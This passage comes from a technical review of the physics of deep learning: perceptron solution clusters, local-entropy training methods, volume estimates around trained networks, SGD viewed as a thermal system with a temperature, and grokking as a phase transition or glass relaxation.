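| A very large connected cluster exists when there are few patterns per weight | Proved |
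| Online algorithms almost never output isolated solutions | Proved |
| The local entropy of the densest regions changes shape near 0.77 and 1.1 | Replica calculation |
| The densest clusters break up at these thresholds | Conjecture |
| Learning becomes hard for all efficient algorithms above them | Conjecture |

Emmanuel Abbe, Shuangping Li and Allan Sly proved that the large cluster exists. Its solutions are connected by paths that flip one weight at a time and pass only through other solutions, yet two of them can differ in nearly all their weights. According to *Rare dense solutions clusters in asymmetric binary perceptrons* (2025), they also proved that smaller clusters, whose width is still proportional to N, exist up to the capacity. The existence of clusters alone therefore cannot explain where algorithms begin to fail. *Algorithmic threshold for high-dimensional projection pursuit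 I* (2026) makes the connection between clusters and algorithmic failure more precise for a broad class of algorithms by defining the clusters as dense trees of solutions.

### When total volume is the wrong guide

Scherlis and Belrose split the log-odds that training ends in region A rather than region B into two terms:

ln [P(A)/P(B)] = ln [V(A)/V(B)] + ln [f(A)/f(B)].

V is the volume of a region under the distribution of starting weights. The factor f is the average amount by which training has raised the probability density there. One version of the volume hypothesis is that the first term remains larger than the second even at the end of training, provided both regions have a low training loss.

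This version fails for the binary perceptron. Let A be the solutions in dense regions and B the isolated ones. Gong and Li's argument shows that solutions with exponentially many close neighbours are an exponentially small fraction of the total, so the first term is negative and its size grows in proportion to N. Efficient algorithms nevertheless end in A, so the second term must outweigh the first. The highest-entropy state therefore describes a solution drawn uniformly at random, but not one found by training. It also generalises worse than the solutions training finds, the opposite of the high-entropy advantage that Yang and colleagues reported for real-valued networks.

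Discrete weights probably cause part of the conflict. If a network with real-valued weights gets every training example right by some margin, small enough changes to its weights leave all the answers right. Every such solution is therefore surrounded by other solutions, although the region they fill may be small. In a perceptron with real-valued weights, the solutions form a single connected region.

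The isolation theorem applies in the limit where the perceptron grows indefinitely with a fixed number of patterns per weight, and a heavily overparameterised network of ordinary size can be far from that limit. For a perceptron with as many weights as the base network of Pakman and colleagues (75,958) and 600 patterns labelled by a teacher, the formula above gives about 19,000 solutions one flip away from a typical solution, or a quarter of all single flips. The expected number falls below one only at about 4,900 patterns. A multilayer network may behave differently, but this estimate makes it doubtful that isolation explains why gradient training beat random sampling in that study.

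However, overparameterisation does not remove the conflict in every model. Zecchina and Perrupato review a two-layer network with a fixed random first layer and N adjustable second-layer weights of ±1. For a fixed set of training examples, no fit exists when N is small. As N grows, fits appear, but the dense clusters are separate and none of the tested algorithms succeeds. When N grows further, the clusters merge and algorithms learn the task. Even then, most solutions are isolated and generalise poorly. The labels come from a teacher, so random labels cannot be the only cause of the conflict, but the inputs are still random and lack the structure of real images.

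The choice of loss may also help reconcile the results. Yang and colleagues compared weights with the same low training loss, which favours large margins, whereas the perceptron theory counts all weights with zero errors. Large margins are a mark of the perceptron's dense regions. The highest-entropy weights at low cross-entropy could therefore belong to dense regions even if most zero-error weights do not. Measuring local entropy around both kinds of weights in one network would test this explanation.

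### Algorithms that seek crowded regions

Researchers soon turned local entropy into training methods. The best known is Entropy-SGD, which Pratik Chaudhari and colleagues, including Zecchina, introduced in 2016. It replaces the loss L with a smoothed version,

L_s(w) = −ln ∫ exp(−L(w′) − γ|w − w′|²/2) dw′.

The integral is large if many settings near w have a low loss, and γ determines how near they must be. Suppose two minima in one dimension have the same loss but curvatures of 1 and 100. With γ = 1, the smoothed loss is higher at the sharp minimum by ½ ln(101/2), or about 1.96. With γ = 1,000, only settings very close to each minimum contribute much to the integral, and the difference falls to about 0.05.

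The gradient of the smoothed loss is γ(w − ⟨w′⟩), where ⟨w′⟩ is the average position of nearby settings, weighted towards those with low loss. Entropy-SGD estimates this average with a short run of Langevin sampling, in which a spring-like force pulls the samples towards w, and then moves w towards the average. Researchers later used the same combination of sampling and spring-like force to estimate learning coefficients. Chaudhari and colleagues reported that Entropy-SGD compared favourably with standard methods in generalisation and training time.

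A related approach trains several copies of a network and pulls their weights toward one another. The copies can all fit the data while staying close together only where good weight settings are densely packed. Focusing belief propagation applies this idea to discrete weights by passing estimated probabilities between the weights and the training patterns. In 2020 Fabrizio Pittorino and colleagues found that Entropy-SGD and a version of SGD with attracting copies both improved generalisation in common image classifiers.

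Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), also from 2020, has a similar aim but lowers the highest loss in a small neighbourhood of the weights instead of an average over it. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* reports that SAM reached minima with larger volumes than ordinary training did and modestly improved test accuracy.

Local entropy is also useful in recurrent networks, where signals circulate among the units until they settle. In *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics*, Scardecchia (2025) counted the stable states of such a network. When each unit's influence on itself exceeds a threshold, rare but extensive dense clusters of stable states appear, and focusing belief propagation can find them. Scardecchia also built a learning rule that stores answers as stable states, and the rule's accuracy depended strongly on this self-influence.

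### Good weights at a distance from a trained network

Replica calculations of local entropy require idealised data, so Bae and Jeong estimated it by sampling in small real-valued networks. They asked how the arrangement of the training labels affects the volume of good solutions around a trained network. Their main network has two hidden layers of 48 units and 2,545 weights.

The training data were 512 points in a square, split evenly between two labels. Bae and Jeong swapped labels between points to produce datasets that ranged from large single-label areas to finely interwoven labels. They measured the interweaving by how often a point's nearest neighbours had the opposite label. They made 60 datasets at each of 18 settings and trained ten networks on each dataset until every network had no training errors.

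They defined the distance r as the root-mean-square change per weight. At r = 1, a typical weight has changed by about 1, and the total distance is √2545, or about 50. At each distance they averaged e^(−100L) over all directions, where L is the training loss plus a small penalty on large weights, and divided the logarithm of the average by the number of weights. A setting of the weights whose L is 0.1 higher contributes e^(−10) times as much to the average, or about 1/22,000. Because so few directions have a low loss, they introduced the factor e^(−100L) in stages, at each stage concentrating the samples on directions with lower L.

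The more interwoven the labels were, the faster the good volume shrank close to the trained network. Further out, it shrank slowly and at nearly the same rate for all datasets. At r = 1, the settings contributing to the volume had an average training accuracy of 0.60 for the most interwoven labels and about 0.93 for the least interwoven. Since 0.60 is not far above guessing, the "good" volume for those labels at this distance consists largely of networks that no longer fit the data. The volume includes them because the measure gives poor settings a low weight instead of excluding them, so the measure does not count solutions as the perceptron theory does.

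Bae and Jeong found that the rate of shrinkage divided by r first rose and then fell with distance. If the loss were a fixed quadratic bowl, this ratio would stay constant or fall. Curvature at the trained weights therefore cannot explain the pattern, and a measure of flatness taken there does not fully describe the landscape further out.

Bae and Jeong found a similar trend with reduced images of handwritten digits. At r = 1, the average training accuracy was 0.979 for telling zeros from ones and 0.893 for telling fours from nines, which look more alike. When they gave the images random labels, the good volume shrank sharply and then grew again over a range of distances, which did not happen with any of the natural digit pairs. They warn that theories based on random labels may describe a special geometry that natural data lack, which is a reason to be cautious about applying the random-label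 perceptron results to real tasks.

### The volume around a trained language model

Scherlis and Belrose measured a single volume around each trained network instead of a curve. A network falls inside this volume if its average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the trained network is below 0.01 and stays below 0.01 along the straight line between their weights. The divergence measures the difference between two sets of predicted probabilities.

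One method measures the region around a solution by choosing a random direction and searching for the distance R at which the predictions have changed too much. For uniform volume in n dimensions, the estimate is proportional to the average of Rⁿ over many directions. The method also weights each distance by a base measure, the Gaussian distribution of the initial parameters.

The estimate is correct on average, but almost every run gives a value that is far too small. Suppose the region is an ellipsoid in 1,000 dimensions, with a half-width of 1 along half the axes and 10 along the others. Its volume equals that of a ball with radius √10, or about 3.16. A random direction has components along all the axes, and the narrow ones limit the distance to the boundary, so the measured distance is nearly always about 1.41. The resulting volume is too small by a factor of about 10³⁵². Directions that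 lie almost entirely along the wide axes would correct the average, but they are too rare to appear in a practical number of samples.

Scherlis and Belrose reduce the error in their volume estimate by sampling flatter directions more often and correcting for this choice. They identify these directions from the running averages of squared gradients that the optimiser Adam already stores. The chance that an estimate exceeds the true volume by a factor of 10^m is at most 10^(−m), so they can treat the larger of two estimates as the better one.

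As the 31-million-weight Pythia language model trained, its estimated volume dropped quickly at first and then declined smoothly. The simpler estimator gave lower values but a parallel trend. The decline makes sense if the model is learning more, because a smaller region takes more information to specify. Part of the decline could come from the bias, which would grow if training made the region's widths more unequal.

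They also compared two image classifiers with 3.4 million weights. They trained one normally and "poisoned" the other by rewarding it for wrong answers on a separate set of images. The poisoned network had the larger volume until about step 30,000. Its volume then fell below the normal network's, at about the time it began to overfit. This agrees with the volume hypothesis, but the comparison covers only the region around one network of each kind. As the binary perceptron shows, the class with the largest individual regions need not have the largest total volume.

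### Sharp minima from larger datasets

Fan, Sandlund and Ko asked in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* whether larger regions always generalise better. They trained networks on different amounts of data and measured the volume around each network using the loss on a small dataset. They used the simpler estimator, with 500 random directions and a loss limit of 0.1 for the image tasks. They argue that the differences between networks are larger than the estimator's errors.

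The standard network reached a test accuracy of 67.5% when trained on only 60 images of handwritten digits, and 97.7% when trained on all 60,000. The network trained on 60,000 images also fits the 60, but in the 60-image loss landscape the region around it is much smaller than the region around the network trained on 60 images. The 60-image problem therefore has solutions that generalise well, but they are sharp, and training on 60 images leads to larger regions that generalise worse.

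This result contradicts the idea that the flattest fit is always the best, but it does not show that an algorithm should look for sharp minima, because most of them are bad. Networks trained with wrongly labelled images added to the training set also had small volumes in the original landscape, and they generalised poorly. The good sharp minima came from training on 59,940 additional correct labels, and volume cannot be used to tell them from the bad ones.

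Adding training examples shrinks almost every region, but those that fit the new examples badly shrink fastest, so more data changes which regions are large. For the digit network, the largest distance from a trained network to the edge of its region fell roughly as D^(−0.18), where D is the number of training examples. A thousandfold increase in data therefore reduces this distance to about 28% of its original value. In a network with 10,000 weights, that would shrink the estimated volume by a factor of about 10^5,500.

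On the image tasks, the regions around networks trained on a given dataset were always larger than those around networks trained on more data. On two other tasks, separating spiral-shaped classes and modular arithmetic, this did not always hold for larger datasets. Fan and colleagues suggest that the combined volume of many small minima, mentioned earlier, explains the exceptions. The measurements cannot confirm this, because volumes on these two tasks varied at least as much between random starts as between dataset sizes.

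## Whether stochastic gradient descent has a temperature

Training would sample all weights of equal loss with equal probability if noise acted on them as heat acts on molecules. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is noisy because it estimates each gradient from a random batch of examples. If this noise acts like heat, a long run at a fixed learning rate ends up sampling weights from the Boltzmann distribution, at a temperature set by the learning rate and batch size.

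### From SGD to the Boltzmann distribution

At each step, SGD averages the gradients of B random training examples and moves the weights from w to

w′ = w − η(∇L(w) + ξ).

Here η is the learning rate, and ξ is the error from using a batch of B examples instead of the whole training set. If the gradients of single examples have variance σ² in every direction, whatever the weights are, then ξ has mean zero and variance σ²/B in every direction.

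Count each step as an amount of time η, so that SGD takes 1/η steps per unit of time. In that time, the true gradient moves the weights by about −∇L. Each step also adds noise with variance η²σ²/B, which comes to ησ²/B per unit of time. For small steps, SGD therefore approximates a Langevin equation, the standard description of a particle in a warm fluid:

dw = −∇L dt + √(2T) db, with T = ησ²/(2B),

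where db is a Gaussian kick with variance dt in each direction. With η = 0.1, σ² = 1 and B = 100, the temperature T is 0.0005. Doubling the learning rate or halving the batch doubles it.

The steady state follows from the flow of probability. If p(w) is the probability density of the weights, the flow at each point is

J = −p∇L − T∇p.

The gradient moves probability toward lower loss, and the noise spreads it out. These effects cancel everywhere if p is proportional to e^(−L/T), the Boltzmann distribution. This distribution exists only if the loss rises fast enough at large weights, or if a cut-off bounds the weights.

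This distribution also minimises the average loss minus T times the entropy. Write F[p] = ⟨L⟩ − T S[p], where S is the Gibbs entropy of p, and let p* be the Boltzmann distribution. Then

F[p] − F[p*] = T ∫ p ln(p/p*) dw.

The integral is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between p and p*, which is positive unless the two are equal. So SGD at a fixed learning rate would balance a low loss against a wide spread of weights, and the loss would end up higher than if SGD minimised it alone.

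Real training breaks several of these assumptions. SGD's noise is uneven, and its steps are not infinitely small. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) points out that a neural network's loss is also highly degenerate.

### One direction of a bowl

For a bowl with curvature h, L = ½hw², one can solve the discrete steps exactly. Each step gives w′ = (1 − ηh)w − ηξ. In the steady state the variance v of the weight is the same before and after a step, so

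v = (1 − ηh)²v + η²σ²/B, which gives v = ησ²/(Bh(2 − ηh)).

Equipartition requires the average loss ½hv to equal half the temperature, so hv is the temperature measured along this direction. It equals T/(1 − ηh/2), which is close to the Langevin value T for small ηh, twice that at ηh = 1, and ten times that at ηh = 1.8. At ηh = 2, each step lands as far past the minimum as it started from it, and no steady state exists.

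If σ² is the same in all directions, they all share one temperature, apart from this correction. But researchers often report that the noise is stronger in sharper directions, and for squared error there is a simple reason. Suppose a network with output f and loss ½(f − y)² has learned the right function, so that only random label errors of variance s² remain. The gradient of one example is then its label error times ∂f/∂w, up to sign. Its variance is s²⟨(∂f/∂w)²⟩, and ⟨(∂f/∂w)²⟩ equals the curvature h. *Finite-step statistical mechanics of scale-invariant learning* (Itin, 2026) uses this relation for networks that learn from a teacher network with noisy labels.

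With σ² = s²h, the curvature drops out of the variance except in the finite-step correction:

v = ηs²/(B(2 − ηh)).

The table compares a flat and a sharp direction for η = 0.001 and B = 100.

| Noise variance σ² | Curvature h | Variance v of the weight | Temperature hv |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 100 | 5.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 5.3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| h | 1 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
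| h | 100 | 5.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.3 × 10⁻⁴ |

When the noise grows with curvature, the weights spread almost equally in both directions, and the sharp direction is about 105 times hotter. Equipartition fails, and no single T describes both directions. The steady state is still Gaussian, but it is the Boltzmann distribution of a different energy, proportional to the squared distance from the minimum. *Weight fluctuations in (deep) linear neural networks* (2023) reports a limit of this kind for a single-layer linear network, in which the weights fluctuate equally in all directions.

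Itin tested the finite-step correction on convolutional networks trained with SGD on small colour images. Along the three sharpest directions of each network, the variance of the weights was typically 1.3 to 2.4 times what the small-step formula predicts. The factor 1/(1 − ηh/2) accounted for this excess up to about ηh = 1. For ηh between 1.4 and 1.9, the variance was about half the corrected prediction. Itin used the noise measured along each direction, so the agreement at lower ηh supports the bowl formula but doesn't imply that the directions share a temperature.

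### A modified potential and circulating weights

Pratik Chaudhari and Stefano Soatto asked what SGD minimises when its noise is uneven. In *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference* (2017), they write the steady-state density as e^(−Φ/T)/Z, with T proportional to η/B and a modified potential Φ in place of the loss. SGD then minimises ⟨Φ⟩ − T S. If the matrix D(w) describes the noise in each direction, the potential and the loss satisfy

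∇L = D∇Φ − T∇·D − j.

The term j is a force that pushes the weights along surfaces of equal Φ. If D is the identity matrix everywhere and j is zero, Φ equals the loss up to a constant.

One can write any positive density p as e^(−Φ/T) by defining Φ as −T ln p. The free-energy statement therefore has little content until someone derives Φ from the loss and the noise, which has been possible only in special cases, such as linear regression.

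The force j matters because a steady state need not be an equilibrium. In equilibrium, every movement is as frequent as its reverse, a condition called detailed balance. If j is not zero, the density stays constant while the weights keep circulating, like water in a stirred cup. Chaudhari and Soatto argue that in deep networks SGD moves in loops around critical points.

Two weights are enough to produce circulation. Take the loss w₁² + w₂² + w₁w₂, and let the noise on the weights correspond to temperatures T₁ and T₂. In the small-step limit, the variances are steady when

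2⟨w₁²⟩ + ⟨w₁w₂⟩ = T₁ and 2⟨w₂²⟩ + ⟨w₁w₂⟩ = T₂.

The average rotation about the minimum is ⟨w₁ẇ₂ − w₂ẇ₁⟩, where the dots denote rates of change. Inserting the gradient gives ⟨w₂²⟩ − ⟨w₁²⟩, which is (T₂ − T₁)/2. If the first weight is hotter, the point (w₁, w₂) keeps circling clockwise on average, just as heat keeps flowing through a metal bar with one hot end and one cold end.

Itin generalises this result. In a bowl with Gaussian noise, detailed balance holds exactly when the curvature and noise matrices commute, after rescaling for any differences in step size. Simulations of two coupled groups of weights were consistent with this. When the groups' noise temperatures matched to within 1%, a measure of circulation was about 5 × 10⁻⁶. It rose to 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ when one group's temperature was 2.1 times the other's, and to 5.0 × 10⁻⁴ when the ratio was 4.2. Both of these higher values were within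 2% of the prediction.

For networks whose loss is not bowl-shaped, Itin measures the difference between the curvature along a step at its start and at its end. Reversing the step flips the sign of this difference, so the average is zero whenever steps and their reverses are equally frequent. In each of 24 runs of a small teacher–student network trained with momentum, the average was at least 13 standard errors from zero. Part of this asymmetry comes from weight decay, which changes the length of the weight vector along each step, so the size of the effect does not measure batch noise alone.

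The modified potential can still favour flat regions. In 2023, Ning Yang, Chao Tang and Yuhai Tu studied a simple model with a valley of equally good minima. They found that uneven SGD noise adds an effective term to the loss, which is smaller where the valley is flatter and grows stronger with the learning rate. This term resembles an entropy term, but its form depends on the noise as well as the volume of the valley.

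### Momentum, Adam, weight decay and schedules

Momentum replaces the current gradient g with a running average, m′ = βm + (1 − β)g. The average contains less noise, but its errors persist from step to step. At small steps these two effects cancel, so the temperature is still T = ησ²/(2B). The stability limit rises from ηh = 2 to 2(1 + β)/(1 − β), which is 38 for the common choice β = 0.9. With that β, a direction with ηh = 1 is only 2.7% hotter than T, whereas without momentum it would be twice as hot. Many programs use m′ = βm + g instead, which makes T ten times as high at the same η and β = 0.9.

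In Itin's main image network, the mean squared gradient was 8 to 50% above the small-step prediction with SGD but 3 to 37% below it with momentum or AdamW (Adam with separate weight decay). Momentum keeps applying old gradients after the weights have moved to places with different curvature. This effect is absent in a quadratic bowl because the curvature is the same everywhere.

Adam divides each weight's step by the root-mean-square of its recent gradients. If noise dominates those gradients, the root-mean-square is σ/√B, and the effective learning rate is η√B/σ. Putting this into the SGD formula gives T = ησ/(2√B), so doubling the batch lowers the temperature by a factor of 1.4 instead of 2. Adam also partly evens out differences in noise. If σ² is proportional to h, and each weight has its own curvature, a direction 100 times as sharp as another is 10 times as hot under Adam and 100 times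 under SGD.

Weight decay shrinks all the weights slightly at each step. In ordinary networks it acts like a penalty ½λ|w|² added to the loss, so it changes the energy in the Boltzmann distribution but not T. In a direction where the loss is completely flat, it limits the variance of the weights to T/λ, which would otherwise grow without bound.

A learning-rate schedule cools the system. Practitioners usually lower η at the end of training, and the bowl formula explains why the loss then drops. But η also sets how fast the weights respond, since a direction needs about 1/(ηh) steps to settle. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Thermodynamic Laws for Large Language Model Training*, calculated the fastest way to cool a bowl. At best, each step raises 1/v by Bh²/σ². To achieve this, one halves the learning rate at once and then lowers it as

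η(t) = (η/2)/(1 + t/t_h), with t_h = 2/(hη).

They simulated 10,000 directions with h = 2 and η = 0.1, for which t_h is 10 steps, and the predicted schedule reached a lower loss than the others they tried. A direction with h = 0.02 would have a t_h of 1,000 steps, so no single schedule is best for all directions. A schedule that cools too fast for the flat directions leaves them out of equilibrium.

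### Fitting a temperature to trained networks

Sadrtdinov and colleagues asked whether any temperature T would make SGD's steady states minimise the free energy U − TS, rather than calculating T from the noise. Their free energy uses the spread of the weights that SGD visits. They trained convolutional networks with 8 or 64 channels on CIFAR-10, with batches of 128 and 1.6 million steps at each of many learning rates. After every step they rescaled the weights to length 1, so that a change in length could not alter the effective step size.

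They measured the average training loss U directly. To estimate the entropy S, they took 1,000 settings from a stretch of the training run and measured the distances between near neighbours. This estimate leaves an unknown constant in S, but the temperature depends only on differences in S. For each learning rate, they set T = dU/dS, the slope of loss against entropy.

This choice makes the slope of U − TS zero at the observed state. The experiment tests whether each observed state has a temperature at which it minimises U − TS among the states at all learning rates, and whether that temperature rises with the learning rate. Both are true if the curve of U against S bends upwards, as it did for the 8-channel network, which could not fit all its training data. Before checking this, Sadrtdinov and colleagues smoothed the curves and left out the smallest learning rates, where training had not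 settled, and the largest, where the entropy no longer changed.

This is evidence for a consistent trade-off between loss and spread, which is a much weaker result than a Boltzmann distribution. The comparison includes only distributions that SGD produced at other learning rates, not all possible distributions. A thousand samples cannot determine an entropy in thousands of dimensions, so the conclusion relies on the estimated entropy rising and falling with the true entropy. The batch size was fixed, so the predicted dependence on η/B remains untested.

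The 64-channel network behaved similarly at learning rates between 0.001 and 0.01. At lower rates, its loss and entropy kept falling, and the fitted temperature fell towards zero. The formula T = ησ²/(2B) may explain this. If one setting of the weights fits every example perfectly, every single-example gradient is zero there, so σ² goes to zero and so does T.

The measured gradients did not match this account exactly. If the full gradient and the single-batch gradients vanish together, they should be proportional. With all 50,000 training images, the batch gradients shrank more slowly, as about the 0.78 power of the full gradient. The exponent approached 1 for smaller training sets, so the network was probably not large enough to fit all 50,000 images exactly.

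### Scale-invariant networks as an ideal gas

Many modern networks contain normalisation layers, which cancel the overall size of the preceding weights. If this holds for all the weights, the loss depends on the direction of the weight vector but not on its length r. The network is then scale-invariant, and weight decay has a different effect.

The gradient of such a network is always at right angles to the weight vector, so each SGD step goes sideways and lengthens the vector slightly. Let σ² now be the variance of the batch gradient per direction at length 1. With d weights, noise increases r² by η²σ²(d − 1)/r² per step, and weight decay reduces it by 2ηλr². They balance at

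r⁴ = ησ²(d − 1)/(2λ).

Sadrtdinov, Lobacheva and colleagues (2025), in *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics*, rewrote this balance as a gas law. They call λ the pressure p and r²/2 the volume V. The effective learning rate for the direction of the weights is η/r², so the temperature is T = ησ²/(2r²). Substituting these definitions gives

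pV = ½(d − 1)T,

the ideal gas law with ½(d − 1) as the gas constant. Stronger weight decay compresses the network as pressure compresses a gas.

They first simulated a loss with three weights and equal noise in all directions. Theory predicts that the steady state is a known distribution on the sphere, and the measured loss and entropy agreed with this prediction. Among the combinations of η and λ they tried, the steady states also minimised, or very nearly minimised, the Gibbs energy, U − TS + pV.

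They then trained a narrow ResNet-18 with 43,692 weights on CIFAR-10, for a million steps per setting. The noise in its training is uneven, so the energy in the theory is an unknown potential Φ, and they could not test whether training minimises a free energy. They defined temperature, pressure and volume, and tested only the length of the weight vector and one relation for the entropy.

Once they used the measured σ², the length agreed with the prediction except at large η and λ. They describe this agreement mainly as a sanity check, because the prediction follows from the balance between noise and decay without any thermodynamics. The noise changed with the settings, mostly with the product ηλ, which is inconsistent with a gas law that has a fixed noise strength.

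The entropy relation is

∂S/∂ln η − ∂S/∂ln λ = ½(d − 1),

with the other hyperparameter held fixed in each derivative. In thermodynamics it is a Maxwell relation, one of the identities that link the derivatives of energy, entropy and volume. After smoothing, the measured entropies satisfied it to within about 3%, which looks like strong support for a thermodynamic description.

Itin later proved that the relation holds whether or not the network is in equilibrium. Suppose a second run uses the same batches as the first, but its starting weights are multiplied by √α, its learning rate is multiplied by α, and its λ is divided by α. The gradient of a scale-invariant loss is divided by √α when the weights are multiplied by √α, so each SGD step becomes √α times as long, while the fraction lost to weight decay stays the same. The second run is therefore an enlarged copy of the first, and its entropy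 is higher by (d − 1) ln √α, which gives the relation.

The 3% agreement therefore checks the entropy estimates and the network's scale symmetry, but it is not evidence of a Boltzmann distribution. Errors in the entropy that depend only on ηλ would also cancel. The relation can fail when a network also has weights without the symmetry. When Itin changed all the learning rates together in a model with three groups of weights and an adjustable output scale, the coefficient was 34.96 instead of 30. With the output scale frozen, it was 30.00.

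### Entropic forces and language models

In physics, an entropic force pushes a system towards states with more arrangements even if their energy is no lower. A stretched rubber band contracts mainly for this reason. Liu and colleagues apply the idea to a valley with a river at the bottom. The loss is

L(x, y) = c(y) + ½a(y)x²,

where y is the position along the river, x the distance from it, and a(y) the steepness of the banks. Noise spreads x quickly, while y changes slowly.

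With constant noise, x has variance T/a(y), so the average slope along the river is c′ + ½Ta′/a. The network moves as if its loss were

c(y) + ½T ln a(y).

The entropy of the spread in x is −½ ln a plus a constant, so this is energy minus T times entropy. If the banks become 100 times as steep, the entropy term rises by 2.3T for each direction across the valley. With enough such directions, the total rise can outweigh the drop in loss along the valley floor, and training stops while the floor still slopes down.

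The size of this force depends on the noise. If the noise variance grows in proportion to a, the spread in x stays the same. For the same increase in steepness from a = 1, the effective loss then rises by 49.5T instead of 2.3T. *Mpemba Effect in Large-Language Model Training Dynamics* (2025) uses the same landscape to study learning-rate schedules and assumes equal noise in all directions for simplicity.

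Liu and colleagues tested parts of the picture on GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million weights. They trained it with Adam for 10,000 steps, lowering the learning rate to a final value η_min over the last 1,000. Except at small values of η_min, the validation loss was close to 3.145 + 110η_min, the linear dependence that the bowl formula predicts. The loss was lowest at about η_min = 0.00005 and rose when η_min was smaller, which they attribute to cooling too fast.

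The straight line supports the idea that noise adds a loss proportional to the learning rate. Each bowl direction adds a loss proportional to the learning rate whatever its noise strength, so the line would be straight even without equipartition and does not test it. Liu and colleagues use the slope to estimate that about 5 million directions, 4% of the total, are steep valleys, but they assume equal noise in every direction and did not measure the number independently. They define temperature as the learning rate and heat capacity as the slope of the line. Their counterparts of the laws of thermodynamics are properties of the two-variable model.

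One experiment tested for an entropic force by comparing runs with main learning rates of 0.0003, 0.0006 and 0.0012 that all ended at 0.0006. Without such a force, and with small enough steps, the final loss should depend only on the sum of the learning rates over all steps. The three curves nearly coincided. Lower learning rates gave slightly lower losses at the same sum, which would fit a valley that narrows gradually. The entropic force was close to zero in this experiment, although the runs covered only the early part of training.

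Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2025), in *Neural Thermodynamics*, use the same term for a different quantity. A finite step down a slope does not end where a smooth flow would, because the gradient changes along the way. To leading order, the flow that matches SGD's steps follows the loss

L + (η/4)⟨|g|²⟩,

where g is the gradient of one batch and the average runs over batches. They call the added term an effective entropy and its slope an entropic force. But training lowers this entropy, whereas a system at positive temperature favours higher entropy, and the term is neither the logarithm of a volume nor the spread of a distribution.

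The theory makes predictions that do not depend on the name. In the network f(x) = uvx, discussed earlier under rescaling, the squared batch gradient is proportional to u² + v², so SGD should drift along the valley uv = 1 towards weights of equal size. A Boltzmann distribution that depends only on the loss would instead have the same density everywhere along the valley floor. Ziyin, Li and Ueda (2023), in *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, had already shown that batch noise has this balancing effect whenever a loss has a rescaling symmetry.

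In deeper ReLU networks without weight decay, the mean squared gradient should become equal in every layer. Ziyin, Xu and Chuang confirmed that the layers of a two-layer network became more balanced as the effective entropy fell, but found no such connection between balance and the training loss. In an image classifier, the gradient grew after the first cut in the learning rate η, which fits a penalty on large gradients that weakens as η falls. These experiments test how well the added term describes SGD's drift, but they do not measure a temperature.

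Ziyin, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Thermodynamic Irreversibility of Training Algorithms*, argue that calling the learning rate a temperature is misleading because it multiplies the gradient as well as the noise, and raising it can reduce fluctuations. They trained a two-layer transformer to reverse sequences of 16 symbols, with 5% of the labels replaced at random. After 1,000 steps, they raised or lowered the learning rate by a factor of five. The transformer's updates fluctuated less at the higher rate, whereas a linear model's updates fluctuated more.

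They explain that a linear model has only one minimum to move around in, while a transformer can move to a region where its gradients are smaller. In the formula T = ησ²/(2B), σ² then falls as η rises, so T need not rise in proportion to η and could even fall. In the ideal-gas experiments on ResNet-18 with a weight decay of 0.1, for example, the temperature calculated from the measured noise fell as the learning rate rose from 0.1 to about 0.3, and then rose again.

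## Whether delayed generalisation is a phase transition or the relaxation of a glass

SGD's noise only roughly resembles thermal noise, so a network may not reach equilibrium in a normal training run. Grokking may be a case where reaching equilibrium takes unusually long. In grokking, a network fits its training data early but does badly on test data for a long time, then generalises quite suddenly. Alethea Power and colleagues first reported this in 2022, in transformers that learned arithmetic modulo a prime number.

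Zhang and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer that learns to add two numbers modulo 67. They trained it on half of the 67 × 67 = 4,489 possible sums and tested it on the other half. The network soon got nearly all the training sums right, but generalised only after about 2,000 steps.

Physicists have proposed two explanations for the delay. One is that memorising and generalising are like two phases of matter, and the network has to cross a barrier between them. The other is that the memorising network is like a glass, which drifts slowly towards equilibrium.

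Test accuracy can rise suddenly even when the underlying scores improve steadily, so a sudden rise doesn't settle the matter. Suppose the right answer's score starts between 9.5 and 10.5 below the best wrong answer's on every test example, and training closes the gap by 1 every 1,000 steps. Test accuracy then stays at zero for 9,500 steps and reaches 100% within the next 1,000.

### Barriers and glasses

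At a first-order phase transition, such as the freezing of water, two distinct states have the same free energy, and the states in between have a higher free energy. Because of this barrier, very pure water can stay liquid below 0 °C. Physicists track the change with an order parameter, a quantity that differs between the phases, such as density.

All parameter settings with the same training loss have the same energy, so a barrier between two test accuracies appears on an entropy map as a dip in entropy between two peaks. If the dip is 30 units deep, a network in equilibrium is about 10¹³ times less likely to be at the bottom than at either peak. As the loss falls, the generalising peak can become higher than the memorising one, and the test accuracy with the highest entropy then jumps.

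A glass forms when a liquid cools so fast that its molecules almost stop moving before they can reach equilibrium. At a suitable temperature, it then relaxes very slowly. Physicists recognise a glass mainly by how it moves:

- Its relaxation time grows enormously as the temperature falls.
- It ages, which means that it changes more slowly the longer it has existed.
- Its molecules rattle for a while in cages formed by their neighbours before they escape.
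- Some of its molecules move readily while others hardly move.

Ageing distinguishes a glass from a system behind a single barrier. If a network needs noise to cross one barrier, its chance of crossing in the next step does not depend on how long it has been behind it.

### The case for a first-order transition

Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, treat grokking as a property of networks in equilibrium. They ask which state a network settles into for a given amount of data, noise and width, and how that state changes as one of these varies.

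In their main model, a network with one hidden layer is trained to output z + ε(z³ − 3z), where z is the component of the input along a fixed direction. The linear part is easy to learn and the cubic part is hard. The order parameter is the overlap Φ between a hidden unit's incoming weights and the fixed direction. Φ is near 0 for a unit that does not respond to this direction and near 1 or −1 for a specialised unit.

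The negative logarithm of the probability of Φ plays the part of a free energy. It is proportional to the number of inputs d, so with many inputs even a small difference between two minima decides where the units are. The outcome depends on one combination of settings,

u = n²v / (dσ⁴),

where n is the number of training examples, σ² the noise strength, and v the variance that each output weight would have without any data. For ε = −0.3, the minimum at Φ = 0 is the deepest until u reaches about 30.2, when minima near 1 and −1 become equally deep.

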